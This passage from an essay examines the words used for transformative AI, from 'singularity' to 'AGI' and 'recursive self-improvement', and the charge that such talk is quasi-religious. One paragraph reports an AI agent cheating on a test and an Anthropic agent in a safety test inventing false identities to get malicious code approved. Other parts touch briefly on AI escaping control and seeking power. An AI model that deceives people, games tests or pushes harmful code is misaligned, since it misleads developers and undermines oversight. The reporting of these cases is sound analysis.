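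Clark quoted Vinge's remark that the singularity is a point where "our models must be discarded". But he then told his audience what to expect and how to share in the benefits, which would be useless advice if their models were about to fail completely. He used Vinge's claim about speed without his claim about unpredictability. His argument did not depend on full self-improvement either. In May, in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) had described an AI that could develop its own successor as something people might build soon.

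Whether the singularity had arrived by December 2026 therefore depends on whose meaning one uses:

| What has to happen | Who uses roughly this meaning | Had it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is better than people at many things | Musk | Yes, and computers passed people at arithmetic long ago |
| AI speeds up science | Clark | Yes in mathematics, less clearly in medicine, where trials take years |
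| People can no longer predict the near future | Altman, in December | Partly: he could not make a confident prediction about 2029 |
| AI sets its own goals and escapes human control | Jackson | No |
| People merge with machines | Kurzweil | No |

### How precise are the substitutes?

Bostrom wanted "more precise terminology", and several terms are now available. "Intelligence explosion" is the most direct replacement, since it names what grows and suggests that the growth is self-reinforcing. It does not specify how fast the growth must be. It also connotes destruction, which Bostrom drew on when he hoped that people could make the "detonation" survivable.

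"Superintelligence" refers to a kind of mind instead of an event, so people can discuss whether one exists without settling how or how quickly it arose. It is hard to decide how far a mind must surpass people, and in what way, to qualify.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would consist of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Each copy might be only a little better than the best human scientist. Bostrom could still count the country as a superintelligence, because his book allows for minds that surpass people through speed or numbers. Max More would have said that it was faster than people but not better in kind.

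"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is the most common of these terms and probably the least precise. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) blames this on a lack of agreement about what intelligence is. Some definitions require only that a system can solve many kinds of problem without special training for each. Others require it to match or surpass people at nearly all of them. A system that was mediocre at everything would meet only the first requirement.

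OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI without the word "intelligence", as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". This is easier to measure, but the work that counts as economically valuable changes over time. Once a machine does a job almost for free, the job may stop being a large part of the economy, and people find other things to pay each other for. Two centuries ago most economically valuable work was farm work, and machines now do nearly all of that.

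Amodei dislikes "AGI", which he calls imprecise and burdened with "sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI" and defines it with a list of properties, such as being able to work on a task for days or weeks and to use a computer in all the ways a person can. The term is vaguer than "AGI", so its meaning depends entirely on the list. People can check the properties one at a time, but they may find that only some are present. Amodei wrote that powerful AI would be able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. AI has since proved a great many unsolved theorems, but critics could argue for years about whether it has written an extremely good novel.

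"Recursive self-improvement" names a mechanism. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) describes the full version as AI that repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. AI had not met that standard by August 2026, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres. But "minimal" is vague. In 2025 Altman wrote that using AI to help with AI research was already "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though not the same as an AI rewriting its own code on its own. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) then reported him as saying that humanity had passed the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

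The mechanism can also work perfectly without causing an explosion. Suppose an AI makes itself 10 percent better, the improved version manages another 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Its final ability, compared with where it started, is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

It will never be more than about 21 percent better, however long it runs. If every round improved it by the full 10 percent, it would be about 117 times as good after fifty rounds. Both cases are recursive self-improvement, but only the second resembles what Good described.

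The term "recursive self-improvement" leaves the size of the gains open, so readers can ask a writer who uses it how large they will be. This is an advantage over "singularity", but journalists are already weakening it. Sanders writes that people often use the newer term as a synonym for the singularity or for what comes just before it. Axios defines the singularity in terms of self-improvement, as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". Readers who learn the new term this way will also pick up the old word's associations.

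Another of Amodei's substitutes is "the AI exponential", which appears in the title of his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The term sounds modest and may understate what he expects. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he wrote that extending the exponential "probably underestimates the likely rate of progress", because AI was already speeding up the work on the next generation of AI. If the growth rate itself rises, growth is faster than exponential.

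### Did the religious charge follow?

The religious associations carried over to the replacement terms. Reviewers of *Superintelligence* wrote of a "God-Machine", although Bostrom had given up the word "singularity". Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, treats AGI, superintelligence and the singularity together. He says that all three serve "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality" as well as magical thinking and religiosity. In his view, replacing "singularity" with "AGI" changes nothing important.

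Grba sometimes conflates the ideas himself. He defines the singularity as a benevolent merging of human and machine intelligence, which is Kurzweil's version, but Grba names Vinge as one of its sources, and Vinge thought it might end in human extinction. Grba also writes that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would emerge, but the second chapter of *Superintelligence* describes several ways it could. His complaint that vague terms leave room for unfounded claims is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on comparing AI with religion.

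The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more historical case in a 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for seven movements that include transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism. They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of these movements, which inherited ideas from eugenics, and that the movements' promise of utopia distracts from harm to people now. In their view, the term "AGI" hardly escapes the singularity's origins, since both come from the same circle of people.

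AGI may be possible wherever the idea came from, but Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on its origins. They argue that engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, but a system meant to do everything has no such purpose. They recommend building systems for well-defined tasks instead.

The attack on Hugging Face is decent evidence for this, because the agent found its own way to cheat on the test. But testers can examine a general system for particular dangers. Axios describes an unusually permissive test in which an Anthropic agent invented false identities and tried to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code. Britain's AI Security Institute reported the episode, which caused no known harm. Such testing can find some dangers, but it can't show that a general system has no others.

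In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker extends the charge to technology billionaires' other hopes, including colonies in space. He argues that these hopes amount to a belief in salvation through technology, and that this belief suits the believers' businesses. The profits don't refute the forecast, since an entrepreneur could make money as easily from a true forecast as from a false one, but they give outsiders a good reason to check it themselves.

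Writers in the recent press often suspect salesmanship, sometimes without mentioning religion. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of Altman's statements to "hustles" and "pitches", and says that even the sincere ones often read like a teenager's first science-fiction novel. Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats the essay's title as an attempt to persuade, since "gentle" suggests that superintelligence will be manageable and even mundane. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger TheZvi thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but objected that he was trying to convince people everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

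Altman also wrote that "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." This repeats, perhaps unintentionally, a promise made for nuclear power that Brin included in his list of secular dreams. The similarity would remain even if Altman had avoided the word "singularity" and called his essay "The Gentle Intelligence Explosion".

### Amodei's warning

Amodei tried to prevent a religious reading by changing his tone as well as his terms. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he explained why he had previously said little about AI's benefits. He was often put off by public figures who talk about the world after AGI as if it were their mission to bring it about, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to view "practical technological goals in essentially religious terms".

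Amodei also wanted to avoid talk of uploaded minds and space exploration. He did not call either impossible, but he thought the tone of such talk brings in "cultural baggage and unstated assumptions" about what kind of future people should want. This is close to Bostrom's complaint about connotations, though Bostrom was objecting to a single word rather than a whole manner of speaking. Amodei used "the Singularity" himself, for the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He rejected that idea for More's reasons, chiefly that experiments and hardware take time.

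A writer can drop the word "singularity" and still sound religious. "Recursive self-improvement will deliver us from death in 2045" is as millenarian as any sentence about the singularity. The word can also appear in a sentence that is not millenarian at all, such as "I put the chance of a singularity, in Good's sense, at 20 percent by 2045."

Critics still found religious themes in Amodei's essay. *Machina Deus*, a post on the blog Continuations, uses it as evidence that humanity's "desire to be ruled by god" is still alive, and describes a deep longing beneath the essay's numbers and footnotes. The South African news site Daily Maverick (2024) noted Amodei's promise to avoid false prophecies of salvation but still called the essay "a praise song" and "a roadmap to Utopia".

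They had some grounds for this. Amodei took his title from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over everyone. He predicted the defeat of most diseases within five to ten years of powerful AI, wrote that many people would be moved to tears, and called his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty". But the charge of wanting a god fits the title better than the argument. The AI he described takes on tasks and asks for clarification "in the way a smart employee would". He spent much of the essay on what would slow the AI down, including how fast cells grow and how long clinical trials take. He also said the good outcome would need great effort from many people, so he was not encouraging them to wait for it.

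In *The Adolescence of Technology* he applied the warning to pessimists. He used "doomerism" for the belief that doom is inevitable, and more generally for thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He wrote that some of the least sensible voices became the loudest in 2023 and 2024, and that they made a backlash certain by using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In a note, he added that "prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom" are unhelpful for much the same reasons.

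"Quasi-religious" could easily become a way to dismiss pessimists without answering them, but Amodei does answer one of their main arguments. Some pessimists hold that training AI on many goals will inevitably teach it to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He replies that this is a plausible story, not a proof, and that real models turn out to have a wide range of humanlike motives instead of one relentless goal. He still thinks an AI might become dangerous in some stranger way. A pessimist could dispute his account of the models, and that dispute would not be about religion.

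Amodei's own writing about danger also contains religious drama. He describes "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and a "final challenge" whose outcome depends on "our spirit and our soul". He hopes humanity will find the strength to prevail "seemingly at the last minute". Thelot could match most of this to her stages of an end-time story. But Amodei says people may fail, and he proposes measures such as export controls on chips. Much like Kurzweil, he thinks nobody can stop the technology but people can greatly change the risks.

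By June 2026, Amodei was also defending himself, even though he was writing about unemployment and tax policy in dry language. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that he had warned about lost jobs so that governments and companies could adapt, not because he was trying to be a "prophet of doom".

### Does the wording change what people think?

Almost everyone in this dispute assumes that the choice of word matters. Hassabis argued with colleagues over a single line of a speech, and MIRI paid attention to what researchers said about its name. Experiments on related words suggest they had reason to think so.

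In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) varied the name they gave to computer systems that make decisions, using "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program" and other terms. The name affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. Neither study tested the word "singularity", and the participants were judging tools rather than forecasts.

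Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz (2011) tested whether the name used for climate change affects belief in it. They asked 2,267 Americans whether they thought it was real, calling it "global warming" for some and "climate change" for others. Among Republicans, 44 percent said that global warming was real and 60 percent said that climate change was. Among Democrats, the figures were about 87 and 86 percent.

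If "singularity" worked the same way, the word would put off people who already distrust the idea and make little difference to its supporters. That could explain why MIRI's supporters liked a name that some researchers might have avoided. But "global warming" and "climate change" also differ in meaning. Someone who remembers a cold winter may doubt that the world is warming without doubting that its climate is changing. "Singularity" and "intelligence explosion" differ in meaning too, so swapping one for the other would not show whether people were reacting to the connotations or to the claim.

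An experimenter could get around this by giving all participants the same description of machines that design better machines, but calling it "the singularity" for half of them and "recursive self-improvement" for the rest. Asking both groups how likely this development is would test whether the word "singularity" makes the forecast harder to believe. Testing Bostrom's worry about utopian connotations would require asking how well participants expect the development to turn out.
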